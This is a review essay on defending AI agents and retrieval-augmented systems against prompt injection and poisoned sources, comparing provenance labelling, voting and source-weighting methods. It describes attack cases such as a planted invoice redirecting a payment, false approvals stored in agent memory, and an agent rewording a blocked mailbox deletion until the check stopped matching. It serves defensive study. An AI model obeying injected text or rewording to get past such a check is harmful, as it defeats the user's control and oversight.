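An agent's trust level is that of the least trusted source it has read, so an agent that reads one untrusted page at the start of a long job needs approval for every protected action afterwards. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that further reading cannot clear this block, because the minimum stays at 0 even if the agent reads trusted documents.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such a system should be compared with agents that ask a person to approve each important action, as many commercial agents already do, rather than with an agent that acts freely. The better measure is then how many approvals each design needs. With OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, an agent that always asked needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. With label checks it needed 32, because the software asked only about actions that broke a rule. FIDES needed 19.

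Their own design, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and tells the model the rules in advance so that it can plan around them. The model must also explain why it needs to open a hidden result before doing so. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19 approvals and completed 73% of the tasks, while FIDES needed 37 and completed 76%. With o3-mini and without any approvals, PRUDENTIA completed 59% of the tasks, FIDES 50%, and the agent that always asked 24%.

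PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which raises its label to trusted. Suppose an email lists ten jobs that each need a protected action. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions, but this also makes everything else in the email trusted, including any instruction the user overlooked. For the invoice, I would prefer that the user approve only the single payment.

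The approval counts come from tests without attacks, and Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would stop any harmful action in a real attack. They acknowledge that people who get too many requests start approving them without looking. Fewer requests should help, but the study had no human participants, so it can't show how often a tired clerk would approve the payment to account 9032.

PRUDENTIA did much better on WASP, a test in which agents use copies of GitLab and Reddit. It needed no approvals and none of the attacks worked, while the ordinary agent was diverted in 15 to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. However, the only tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, which don't require the agent to read what other users wrote. Handling an invoice is harder because the agent needs information from the untrusted text.

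APPA keeps labels from spreading by letting the agent read untrusted material in a temporary branch, which is a copy of its conversation. The branch gets the lower label, and when it ends, only an answer from a fixed list returns to the main conversation, which keeps its original label. Someone who controls the material can still make the branch choose the wrong answer, so Kravchenko and colleagues let the operator decide whether to trust it.

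If APPA blocks an action, it looks for a permitted way to proceed, such as a required earlier step or an approval. The approval covers only that exact action, so the clerk's permission to pay £2,400 to one account can't be reused for another. Before running an action, APPA also checks the label the action would produce. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential file and emails it in one step, because checking only the current label would miss the file.

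On an OWASP benchmark and a set of business tasks, APPA completed between 64% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. That is a better balance of security and task completion than FIDES achieved on AgentDojo, but the tasks, models and rules were different.

### Checking copied text instead of the whole context

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that stores fingerprints of 12-character stretches of the text an agent reads, along with their source. When the agent proposes an action that crosses a protected boundary, the software looks for those stretches in the text the agent is about to send or save. Because this doesn't lower the trust of the whole conversation, an agent could read an untrusted page and carry on with unrelated work.

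AGATE separately checks whether anyone authorised the action. Only the operator's settings or a real approval from the program running the agent count as authorisation. In one test, a file in the agent's memory falsely claimed that the user had permanently approved certain refunds. No tools had been approved in advance, so AGATE blocked the refund, because text in a file doesn't count as authorisation. If the operator had given the agent general permission to use the refund tool, the refund would have passed this check, and only the check on copied text could have stopped it.

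Rewording can defeat the check on copied text. In another test, AGATE blocked an agent from permanently deleting a simulated mailbox. The agent then reworded its request, the text no longer matched, and the deletion went ahead. FIDES would not have this problem, because its labels carry over to everything the model writes after reading untrusted text.

AGATE also blocked at least one step in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing tasks, with eight blocks in total. In five of the blocks, the agent had a good reason to reuse text from a file, and two others were false matches on file names. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many of those tasks failed because of the blocks.

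AGATE's attack success rate is unclear. In 12 business scenarios, agents made the tool call the attacker wanted in all 12 on a platform where AGATE only recorded events, and in 2 on a platform where it could block them. One of those two was a mailbox deletion, and the other may have been a legitimate message. The two platforms also differ in other ways, so AGATE may not account for the whole reduction.

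### Learning which action to allow

In *PROVISO*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also use an invoice to explain their system. The user names account B, but a line in the invoice directs payment to account C. They would take the amount from the invoice but not the account. They train a small neural network on past cases, with trusted and outside information marked separately, rather than giving the software this rule. The network compares the agent's proposed action with an alternative, such as refusing or paying account B, and picks the one it predicts will be safer and more useful.

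On AgentDojo, with Google's Gemma 4 31B as the agent, PROVISO completed 88% of tasks without attacks and 85% under attack, and 0.28% of attacks succeeded. SecAlign, a defence that trains the model itself to ignore injected instructions, completed 89% without attacks and 83% under attack, and 3.46% of attacks succeeded.

PROVISO with Gemma 4 completes far more tasks than FIDES did with GPT-4o, but Gemma 4 is a much newer model, and Yan and colleagues didn't test FIDES. Unlike FIDES, PROVISO offers no security guarantee. If each attack had an independent 0.28% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Yan and colleagues also didn't test attacks designed specifically against PROVISO, and a learned system may have weaknesses that only such attacks reveal.

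It is also unclear how much of the AgentDojo result is due to provenance. In that test, PROVISO received outside text as part of each possible course of action, not as separately marked information. It also ran both courses in a copy of the environment before choosing. A company could do this with files, but doing it with payments would require a realistic simulation of its bank.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) addresses mistakes that agents make without being attacked. In its example, a user asks the agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent sends him $30 instead. The paper's system, ProvenanceGuard, uses a language model to check whether the choice of tool and each detail of the action can be traced to the user's request or to earlier results. It also checks whether the request could reasonably mean something else,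 in which case the agent should ask the user.

They compared the system with a language model that only judged whether each action was acceptable. On a set of agent records from Agent-SafetyBench, the system let through 2.1% of misaligned actions, compared with 44.3% for the language model. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks, the system let through 18.7% instead of 32.4%, and interrupted 13% of successful tasks instead of 31%.

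These results provide little evidence about attacks. ProvenanceGuard accepts earlier tool results as evidence, so it might well trace account 9032 to the email and determine that the agent hadn't made the number up. To stop the payment, the software would also need to check whether the company trusts the email's sender.

### Notes an agent writes for itself

Suppose the agent reads the false invoice in March and saves a note that the paper supplier now uses account 9032. In April it starts a new conversation, finds the note and prepares the next payment. If the system treats the agent's own notes as trusted, the context has trust 1 and the payment goes through. This breaks no rule, because the untrusted email is no longer in the context.

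The system can prevent this by storing a label with the note, using the same rule as before:

trust(note) = min(trust of everything in the context when the agent wrote it)

The note then has trust 0, and when the agent reads it in April, so does the context. In the formal model by Costa and colleagues, anything a tool writes likewise gets a label based on the action and the data behind it. The label has to stay with the note whenever the agent copies, shortens or merges it. An agent that handles outside email every day will gradually fill its memory with untrusted notes, so somebody has to review the useful ones.

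When an agent tries to change a protected memory file, AGATE keeps the change as a draft until the operator accepts it. This works only for the file-editing tools AGATE monitors, so an agent that can run system commands might change the file another way. Reviewing every note from a busy agent would also be a lot of work for the operator, who could instead require review only for notes about payments or permissions.

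There is little evidence on how well these methods work from start to finish. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets in their survey of agent traces and found none that tests the whole chain of provenance.

Records of where a memory came from may also help an agent find it. Some of the same researchers tested this in *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, September 2026). They used records of artificial computer tasks in which agents had really run the tools. They asked 2,000 questions about 1,207 of these records and measured how often a system could fit all the necessary evidence into 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 words.

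An ordinary system that split each record into pieces of equal length succeeded on 53.7% of the questions. Splitting the text by the tool input or output it came from raised this to 72.8%. Part of the gain may come from leaving out the agent's messages, which never contained the evidence for these questions. The team then trained a network to use links between events, such as a file name from one tool's output appearing in a later command. This raised the success rate to 77.3%, but the benefit depended heavily on the question.

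| Type of question | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| One fact from one event | 84.2% | 84.4% |
| A fact connected to an earlier or later event | 75.9% | 79.9% |
| Several facts from different events | 50.4% | 62.3% |

The links made no detectable difference for single facts. They also didn't help when the system could return only 256 tokens, and the share of evidence it found fell slightly. For questions that needed evidence from several events, the gain was large when the events were two links apart, but the team found no clear gain at one link or at three or more. A simpler method that followed links without training did worse than ignoring them.

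All of this concerns finding evidence, not deciding whether to trust it. The team planted no false notes. A system that follows links better might also be better at finding the note about account 9032, and the note's trust label would still have to stop the payment.

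## The case for searching openly and judging the text automatically

Supporters of open search want software to examine a text's content, which trust labels don't reflect. They would let a system search as widely as it can, compare the passages it finds, and give little weight to any that look planted or disagree with the rest.

Their main argument is that no panel of experts can approve sources in advance for everything people ask about, including new products, local events, software faults and last week's news. Few publishers sign their text, and the author of a useful forum post probably never will. The hospital can manage with a few hundred approved documents, but a general assistant with the same restriction would have to decline many questions and would probably miss pages like the Turkish correction that Mike Caulfield described to NPR.

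Software can compare ten pages every time somebody asks a question, which no reviewer could do. Comparison may also catch faults that a check of origin misses. An outdated but approved guideline would still have a valid signature, but comparing it with nine newer pages that contradict it might reveal the problem. Planted text can't be completely hidden either, because it has to rank high for the question and change the answer, and software can measure both.

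### Filters that look for odd passages

The simplest filters compute one number for each passage and discard it if that number is unusual. One such number is perplexity, which measures how unlikely the wording is according to a language model. It is high for passages that contain strange strings of characters added to improve their ranking. Another is the length of the passage's embedding. A long embedding helps a passage rank high in systems that don't divide by length when comparing embeddings.

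Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, tested the perplexity and length filters against nine attacks. They set each filter's threshold at the highest value among 1,000 random clean passages. On Natural Questions, the smaller Wikipedia collection from Zou and colleagues' experiment, the perplexity filter missed every planted passage from all nine attacks. On HotpotQA, another Wikipedia collection, it caught every passage from two of the attacks. A single strange passage in the clean sample can push such a threshold too high, which may explain the difference. On both collections, the perplexity filter missed all the planted passages like those of Zou and colleagues, which GPT-4 wrote in fluent English. The length filter missed 60% of these passages on Natural Questions and wrongly flagged 9% of the clean passages it checked.

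Newer filters use more specific clues. GMTP finds the words that contribute most to a passage's match with the question, hides them, and has a language model predict them. If the words are very hard to predict, somebody may have inserted them only to improve the passage's ranking. TrustRAG groups the retrieved passages by their embeddings and looks for a tight cluster, since passages that one attacker wrote for one question tend to resemble each other. It then compares the remaining passages with what the model learned in training.

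Both clues can miss planted text, because fluent text may contain no improbable words and a single passage doesn't form a cluster. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, object more generally to judging passages by the model's own knowledge, because a system retrieves text to supply what the model doesn't know. If a passage describes a drug approved last month, for example, the model has nothing to compare it with.

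### One vote for each passage

A system can limit the influence of any one passage instead of trying to recognise planted ones. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, in which the model normally reads each passage separately and either answers from it or replies "I don't know". Software then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it, but not the answers drawn from other passages, because the model never sees them together.

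With multiple-choice questions, the software can simply take a vote. Suppose the system retrieves k passages, of which m are planted. Among the clean passages, c lead to the correct answer and w happen to lead to the attacker's answer. The attacker can do no better than have all m planted passages support that same wrong answer, which gives it w + m votes. The correct answer therefore wins if

c > w + m

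If no clean passage supports the attacker's answer, w is 0, so the correct answer only needs more than m votes. The table shows this for ten retrieved passages.

| Planted passages | Clean passages supporting the planted answer | Correct votes needed | Most correct votes possible | Guaranteed win possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | No |
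| 5 | 0 | 6 | 5 | No |

With three planted passages, the correct answer wins if four of the seven clean passages support it and none of the other three supports the planted answer. With five planted passages, the correct answer can at best tie. Clean passages that don't answer the question provide no vote, so in practice an attacker may need fewer than five.

When the inequality holds, the attack cannot succeed, whatever the planted passages contain. This guarantee is more valuable than a good test result because it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But it wouldn't have helped in Zou and colleagues' main experiment, where the system retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five. Xiang and colleagues point out that a person who had only those passages couldn't find the right answer either.

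Most questions aren't multiple choice, and a simple vote would count "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. RobustRAG instead extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and has the model write a final reply using only the common ones. If a keyword must appear in at least two answers and there is one planted passage, "Fuji" is dropped unless a clean passage also mentions it. A second version, meant for longer texts, builds the reply word by word. At each step, the model reads each passage separately and gives each possible next word a probability, and RobustRAG adds up the probabilities for each word. Every probability is between 0 and 1, so one passage can change a word's total by at most 1.

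On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct under any attack of the size they allowed, which in most of their tests was one planted passage among ten. Even against an attack that small, the proof covered only about half of the questions the system normally got right. Actual attacks did worse than the proofs allow for, with their success rate falling from over 90% to around 10%.

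### Keeping the passages that agree

Reading passages separately loses information, particularly when a good answer needs facts from several of them. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) generates an answer from each passage but uses these answers only to choose which passages to keep. A small model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the software finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it picks the one with the higher-ranked passages. In the paper's five-passage example, it keeps {1, 2, 3} over {1, 2, 5}. The main model then reads the chosen passages together and writes the final answer.

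They tested this with one planted instruction among ten passages. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, the scores out of 100 were as follows.

| Task and system | No attack | Planted passage ranked first | Planted passage ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions, ordinary system | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| Short questions, RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Short questions, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
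| Biographies, ordinary system | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Biographies, RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

When there was no attack, ReliabilityRAG lost almost no performance, while RobustRAG lost about 20 points on biographies. The comparison is a little unfair to RobustRAG, because Shen and colleagues used its keyword version rather than the word-by-word version designed for texts like biographies.

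The mathematical guarantee for ReliabilityRAG holds when up to a fifth of the passages are planted. It also requires the small model to make few mistakes in detecting contradictions, and it is strong only when there are many passages. The small model that Shen and colleagues used scores about 91% on ordinary test pairs but 70% on pairs that people wrote to fool such models. An attacker's text will probably be more like the second kind.

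For larger searches, the system draws 20 random samples of two passages from the top 50, answers from each sample, and keeps the answers that agree. Shen and colleagues report decent accuracy even when 40% of the passages are planted, which sounds much better than the one-fifth limit. However, they planted the false passages at the bottom of the ranking, and the sampling favours the top. In their main tests, each passage has 0.9 times the chance of the one above it. With those weights, the last 20 of 50 passages together account for only about 3.7% of the draws:

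(0.9³⁰ − 0.9⁵⁰) / (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) ≈ 0.037

On average, only one or two of the 40 passages drawn for a question would then be planted. The system mostly avoids the attack because it doesn't read that far down the list.

Preferring high-ranked passages is reasonable for web search, because search engine companies have worked for over two decades to make the top places hard to manipulate, as Shen and colleagues argue. It makes less sense for a collection that ranks passages only by embedding similarity, where planted passages can dominate the top results and the preference would help the attacker.

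### Learning which sources to believe

A system could also give more weight to sources that have been right before. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies a passage's similarity to the question by a score for its source's reliability. A planted passage with a similarity of 0.9 from a source rated 0.3 would score 0.27, while a genuine passage with a similarity of 0.7 from a source rated 0.8 would score 0.56. The ratings are difficult to get without paying people to check facts.

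Hwang and colleagues estimate them from agreement. Their system, RA-RAG, puts the same 200 checking questions to each of N sources and gives all sources equal weight at first. The most popular answer to each question counts as correct for the moment. The software then works out each source's reliability r and its new weight v:

r = answers that match the winner / answers given

v = N × r − 1

The method repeats the vote with the new weights, and continues voting and reweighting until the weights settle. With nine sources, a source that matched the winning answer 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and one that matched it 10% of the time gets −0.1, so its support counts slightly against an answer.

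The test of RA-RAG used Natural Questions and nine artificial sources. Good sources were right 90% of the time and bad ones 10%. The table gives the percentage of questions that a small Llama model answered correctly.

| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Equal votes | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
| 4 | 45.8 | 63.4 | 69.6 |
| 7 | 29.4 | 32.7 | 55.8 |

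Two good sources could prevail over seven bad ones because each bad source picked one of nine wrong answers at random, independently of the others. Two bad sources that both answered wrongly would therefore agree only about one time in nine, while the good sources usually agreed with each other. Sites in a propaganda network, by contrast, repeat the same story.

Suppose five of the nine sources collude and always give the same wrong answers. All weights are equal in the first round, so the colluders win every question by five votes to at most four. Each colluder then gets a reliability of 1 and a weight of 8, while an honest source that never agrees with them gets a reliability of 0 and a weight of −1. Further rounds give the same result.

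Even four colluders could outvote five good sources, because honest sources don't cover every question. In the artificial test, each source had relevant documents for 60% of the questions. Five good sources would supply 5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 2.7 correct votes per question on average, against four from colluders who answer everything. The colluders would win about three quarters of the questions outright in the first round, and the new weights would strengthen them. Hwang and colleagues didn't run this test, so the three-quarters figure comes only from arithmetic. Colluders could also answer all the checking questions honestly and lie only about the one subject they care about.

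*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) proposes scoring sources by how informative their agreement is, not by how often they agree with the majority. Two sources that accept every claim will often agree, but this reveals little about either of them. If they accept and reject the same claims more often than chance would explain, that is better evidence that both are reporting something real. This scoring should discourage sources from following the majority, but it may not stop a group of sites with a shared script, since their agreement also goes well beyond chance.

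Hwang and colleagues did try their estimates on three real sources, two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news.

| Source | Estimated reliability | Reliability according to fact-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Politician B | 0.539 | 0.606 |
| Account on X | 0.660 | 0.738 |

These are close, especially for the first politician. But the politicians' claims came from PolitiFact, a site where journalists check claims, and the software looked for evidence through Google News, so it may well have found articles by the fact-checkers themselves. If so, the method was partly collecting expert judgements already published, which is useful but doesn't show that software can replace expert judgement. Hwang and colleagues say the method works less well on specialised topics, where there are few sources to compare, and suggest using expert knowledge there.

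Any such method also needs a record of which passages come from the same source. If an attacker can register ten domains and get ten votes, the weights offer little protection. Supporters of open search therefore need some of the same records as supporters of verified origin, and RA-RAG in particular can't run on a collection that stores only text and embeddings.

### Finding the responsible passage after a complaint

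If nobody kept provenance records, the hospital can still investigate a wrong answer with RAGForensics or RAGOrigin.

RAGForensics retrieves passages in batches and has a language model judge which were planted to produce the wrong answer. RAGOrigin, which Zhang and colleagues developed, relies on scores instead. To narrow the search, it first ranks the collection by similarity to the question, then gives the model five passages at a time and checks whether the same wrong answer comes back. It stops when half of the batches tried so far have failed to reproduce the answer. If the first batch reproduces it and the second doesn't, the suspects are the top ten passages.

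Each suspect then gets three scores:

- The similarity between its embedding and the question's
- How well a small language model can predict the question after reading the passage
- How probable the small model finds the wrong answer after reading the passage

The software puts the three on a common scale and averages them. It then splits the suspect texts into two groups by score and treats the higher group as planted. This avoids choosing a threshold, but it will label some texts as planted for any complaint, even if the model just made a mistake. Somebody therefore has to establish first that planted text was the cause.

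Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on Natural Questions, using five attacks that planted a particular answer and four designed to make the system refuse to answer.

| Attack and method | Planted passages missed | Clean suspects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Particular answer, RAGForensics | 0–1% | 4–5% |
| Particular answer, RAGOrigin | 0% | 0–3% |
| Refusal, RAGForensics | 61–80% | 0–2% |
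| Refusal, RAGOrigin | 0% | 0–1% |

RAGOrigin's overall accuracy was 98 to 100% on this collection and 97 to 100% on HotpotQA. After the team removed the passages RAGOrigin had flagged, no attack succeeded more than 1% of the time on any of five collections. With RAGForensics, the refusal attacks still succeeded 55 to 97% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues think RAGForensics failed because the planted passages contained instructions that misled the model judging them. This is a problem for any defence that has a language model read suspicious text and give a verdict, since the judge can be misled in the same way as the model it protects. RAGOrigin does not have a model give a verdict on a passage, which probably makes it harder to mislead in this way.

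These figures for RAGForensics come from a competing team, but Kapelinski and Kreutz's test also favoured RAGOrigin. RAGOrigin took about two seconds per complaint on a machine with eight graphics processors, which is far slower than looking up a stored record but fast enough for an investigation. Like a record lookup, it helps only after somebody has noticed a wrong answer.

### Attackers who know the defence

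Critics expect attackers to study whichever filter a system uses and write text that passes it. Xiang and colleagues agree that defenses in AI security often fail this way, and say they want proofs because stronger attacks have repeatedly overturned claims based on testing alone.

Zhang and colleagues tried to answer the objection by attacking their own method, RAGOrigin. They assumed an attacker who knew exactly how it works and padded the planted passages with other text to lower their scores. On Natural Questions, RAGOrigin still found nearly all the planted passages, with an accuracy of at least 97%. That is encouraging, but the people who design a defence are not always the best at breaking it, and an outside team with more time might find a stronger attack.

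Proofs have the opposite weakness. They cover every attack within a stated limit, but an attacker can exceed that limit. Planted passages are easy to write, so an attacker who can get six into the collection needs little more effort than for one. This is harder on the open web, where all six pages have to reach the top results for the same question.

### When only one page has the answer

Comparing passages only helps when more than one of them answers the question. If Thomas Germain's page is the only one of ten retrieved that discusses hot-dog-eating journalists, it wins the vote unopposed. RobustRAG even lowers its keyword threshold when few passages answer the question, so that it doesn't discard every keyword, which means a single page can decide the reply.

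An operator could require at least three supporting sources and have the assistant say it doesn't know when it finds fewer. That would have stopped Germain's story, but it would also suppress true information that has appeared in only one place. When a regulator withdraws a drug in the morning, its own notice may be the only correct page until the afternoon, while nine older pages still recommend the drug. An assistant that followed the majority of those ten pages would give a doctor dangerous advice. It would get this right if experts had listed the regulator as the authority on withdrawals, or if it gave special weight to the regulator's signed notices.

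Counting votes also assumes that sources reach their conclusions independently. Fifty news sites that carry the same agency report will count as fifty votes, and if the agency made a mistake, the majority will be wrong even without an attacker.

### Cost and independent testing

Reading ten passages separately takes ten requests to the model plus one for the final answer, while an ordinary system makes only one request. ReliabilityRAG also compares up to 45 pairs of answers. A system can send the ten requests at the same time, and the model reads each passage only once or twice, which limits the extra delay and expense. These may be acceptable for questions about doses but hard to justify for restaurant recommendations.

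The number of sources matters more. In one of Hwang and colleagues' tests, querying all 1,000 sources with GPT-4o-mini cost 9.6 cents per question. RA-RAG instead starts with the most reliable source and stops once four have produced an answer. It averaged fewer than nine requests and cost under a tenth of a cent per question, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

Nearly all results in this field come from teams testing their own methods against other people's, and the new method usually wins. RobustRAG's results vary widely with the test conditions. In Shen and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, a single planted passage lowered RobustRAG's score by at most about three points. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, also on Natural Questions, its score fell from 67.6% with one bad source to 20.1% with seven, below the 25.3% the same model scored with no retrieval at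 all. Both results fit the voting inequality, but the hospital could not use either to predict how its own system would perform without knowing how many planted passages that system is likely to retrieve.

The tests also use small or old models. Mistral-7B, which Xiang and colleagues were already using in 2024, writes the answers in the default set-up of *PRA-RAG* (2026), a newer method with a mathematical guarantee. In that set-up, one of the eight retrieved passages is planted (20%, rounded down). A current model might notice a contradiction that Mistral-7B would miss, and so need less help from voting. It could also follow a well-written lie more closely. The hospital could find out by planting harmless false passages in a copy of its own collection and running the model it uses.

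## What vetted collections gain and cost compared with open web search

A vetted collection will leave some questions unanswered, while an open search will sometimes rely on sources an expert would reject. Few researchers have measured both problems together. The most direct comparison comes from Iceland, where a public information service tried both methods on the same questions in 2026.

### The same questions, answered twice

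Iceland scheduled a referendum for 29 August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining the European Union. Evrópuvefur, a service at the University of Iceland that explains the EU to the public, prepared to reopen for the campaign with a language model writing its answers. The state pays for the service but doesn't control what it publishes. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested two versions of the service before it opened to the public.

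One version drew only on about 670 articles from Evrópuvefur's archive. Experts wrote them between 2011 and 2013, editors approved them, and nobody has updated them since. The other searched the web. Its prompt instructed the model to prefer a list of trusted domains and to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites, but no software enforced this. Both versions used Google's Gemini models.

The service had no users yet, so the team had a model write 287 questions based on material from esbvaktin.is, a site that checks claims about the referendum. The questions covered policy, history, other countries' experience and common misconceptions. This method probably favoured web search, because the questions came from material already online in 2026. The web version cited esbvaktin.is more than any other site.

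Five paid social-science students with a background in European affairs (three master's students, one doctoral student and one undergraduate) judged the answers, though the paper calls them domain experts. They made 551 evaluations of 449 answers, using seven yes-or-no criteria such as whether an answer was accurate, read well in Icelandic or could be published after minor edits. Separately, they flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

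| | Vetted articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed answers with a flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Evaluations in which the answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Factually accurate, all evaluations | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| Factually accurate, if it addressed the question | 89% | 85% |
| Relevant sources, if it addressed the question | 78% | 65% |
| Publishable after minor edits, if it addressed the question | 87% | 72% |

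The vetted version left about half of the questions unanswered, usually with a note that its material didn't contain enough information. When it did answer, reviewers rated its answers at least as highly as the web version's. The four-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the differences in relevance and publishability probably aren't. Einarsson and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because the two versions answered different sets of questions. The archive may have covered the easier ones.

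### How harmful a bad answer has to be

These percentages imply that roughly 42 of every 100 vetted answers (0.485 × 0.87 × 100) addressed the question and were nearly ready to publish, while another 6 addressed it but weren't fit to publish. The same calculation for web search gives 66 and 26. Web search therefore supplied 24 more nearly ready answers per hundred, but also 20 more that were unfit to publish.

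Suppose that a good answer is worth 1, that no answer is worth 0, and that a bad answer does harm h. Then

value of the vetted version = 42 − 6h

value of the web version = 66 − 26h

The two are equal when h = 24/20 = 1.2. If a bad answer does more than 1.2 times as much harm as a good answer does good, the service should use the vetted collection. The value of h is surely much higher for a question about a drug dose, but it may well be lower for one about how Norway trades with the EU, particularly if the reader can check the answer elsewhere.

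This estimate is crude and doesn't come from the paper. Some unpublishable answers needed only a better source and would have misled nobody. A refusal can also do harm if it sends the reader to an ordinary search engine and the same partisan sites. The archive's age biases the estimate the other way. Evrópuvefur tested a collection that hadn't been updated for 13 years on questions about a current debate, so an up-to-date collection would probably have answered more than half of them. The study doesn't report how much work the updating would take.

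### What the reviewers flagged

The 35% and the 6% in the first row of the table measure different faults. Because editors had already approved the vetted articles, reviewers could flag those only as outdated, whereas they could flag web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The figures therefore can't show how much more trustworthy the vetted articles were. Reviewers could also see the sources, so they knew which version they were judging.

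The 35% is still informative about web search on its own. Reviewers called 87 web sources untrustworthy and 23 irrelevant. In their written comments, they most often objected to partisan outlets, opinion pieces, and second-hand reports when the original was available. One reviewer flagged an article cited to support a fact, but accepted the same article elsewhere as evidence of what people were saying in the debate. That judgement can't be recorded in a list that only approves or rejects each source.

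About 10% of the web citations were flagged, but more than a third of the answers contained at least one flagged citation because each answer cited nearly six sources on average. Reviewers thought that 47% of the answers with a flagged citation were still publishable after minor edits, compared with 81% of those without one.

Most flags reflect only one reviewer's opinion. Only 82 of the 449 answers had a second reviewer, and both reviewers flagged a source in just six of these. Agreement on the seven criteria, measured by Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.83 for whether an answer kept to a suitable scope to 0.29 for whether it was publishable. The low agreement on publishability also weakens the estimate above, which relies on those verdicts. Einarsson and colleagues also acknowledge that people who study the EU may favour it, and that this could affect which outlets they distrust.

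### Good writing with weak sources

An editor who reads only the answer may not notice a weak source behind it. Web answers with a flagged source addressed the question almost as often as the others (90% against 93%) and kept to a suitable scope almost as often (90% against 95%). The gaps were wider for reading well in Icelandic (73% against 83%) and for being free of invented content (84% against 92%).

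None of these four differences was statistically significant, and Einarsson and colleagues conclude that an answer's fluency is unrelated to the quality of its sources. That seems a little too strong, because all four differences point the same way, and with only 65 flagged answers the study could easily have missed a modest effect. But even if the ten-point difference in readability is real, it is far too small to help an editor pick out the answers with bad sources, so somebody still has to open the links.

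### A list that the model may ignore

To test whether the list of trusted domains had any effect, the team ran the 287 questions through web search twice more, once with the prompt's section on choosing sources and once without it. Listed domains received 21% of 1,183 citations with the list and 12% of 1,330 without it. Even with the list, about four in five citations went to other domains.

The model mostly didn't follow its instructions, which is all this test measured. The reviewers didn't assess the sources, and a citation outside the list may still be a good one. A developer who needs the model to stay within a list needs an enforced domain filter rather than instructions. That filter would have blocked most of the pages cited here, however, and might have left some questions unanswered, as happened with the vetted collection.

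The version of the service that the reviewers judged never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in 287 web answers. In the later test, the service unexpectedly cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. Both versions used the same model and questions and nearly identical prompts, but the software collected the citations in a different format and the runs were a few days apart.

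The political balance also changed. Einarsson and colleagues used a national survey to estimate the political leaning of each news outlet's audience as the share of its readers on the right minus the share on the left. The outlets cited in the original answers had a citation-weighted score of +0.17, compared with about zero for the population and −0.01 in the later test. The original figure is based on only 153 citations of nine outlets, and an outlet's audience doesn't determine the slant of each article. Even so, a technical adjustment that nobody considers an editorial decision could change which side of a referendum debate a public service draws on.

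### Whether other search systems choose better sources

The Icelandic team tested one family of models in one language. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the sources chosen by 12 systems: eight language models with web search, three search tools made for AI systems, and ordinary Google Search. The systems returned 3,996 sources for 100 questions, 20 each from collections of shopping queries, factual claims, debates, forum posts and puzzles that need several facts.

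Every source received a score from 1 to 5 on each of eight criteria. Three concern the content (relevance, accuracy and objectivity), and five concern the page around it (freshness, disclosure of ownership, a named and qualified author, the domain's reputation and a clear layout). The overall score, out of 100, gives the content criteria extra weight.

| System | Relevance | Accuracy | Domain's reputation | Overall score |
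|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.92 | 4.77 | 4.74 | 89.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.33 | 4.51 | 4.33 | 83.4 |
| Gensee | 4.44 | 4.43 | 4.10 | 81.8 |
| Google Search | 3.95 | 4.22 | 4.23 | 79.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.63 | 4.13 | 3.99 | 79.4 |
| Tavily | 3.55 | 4.07 | 4.16 | 78.3 |

GPT-5 scored well above the other 11 systems, which were within about five points of one another. Gemini 3 Pro, the model in the Icelandic prompt test, came eighth. Evrópuvefur might therefore have had fewer flagged sources with a different model, although questions in English about shopping and trivia are a poor guide to how well a model finds sources on a referendum in Iceland. GPT-5's results also show a small version of the Icelandic trade-off, since its sources scored highest for accuracy and reputation but were less relevant to the question than those from Gensee and Grok.

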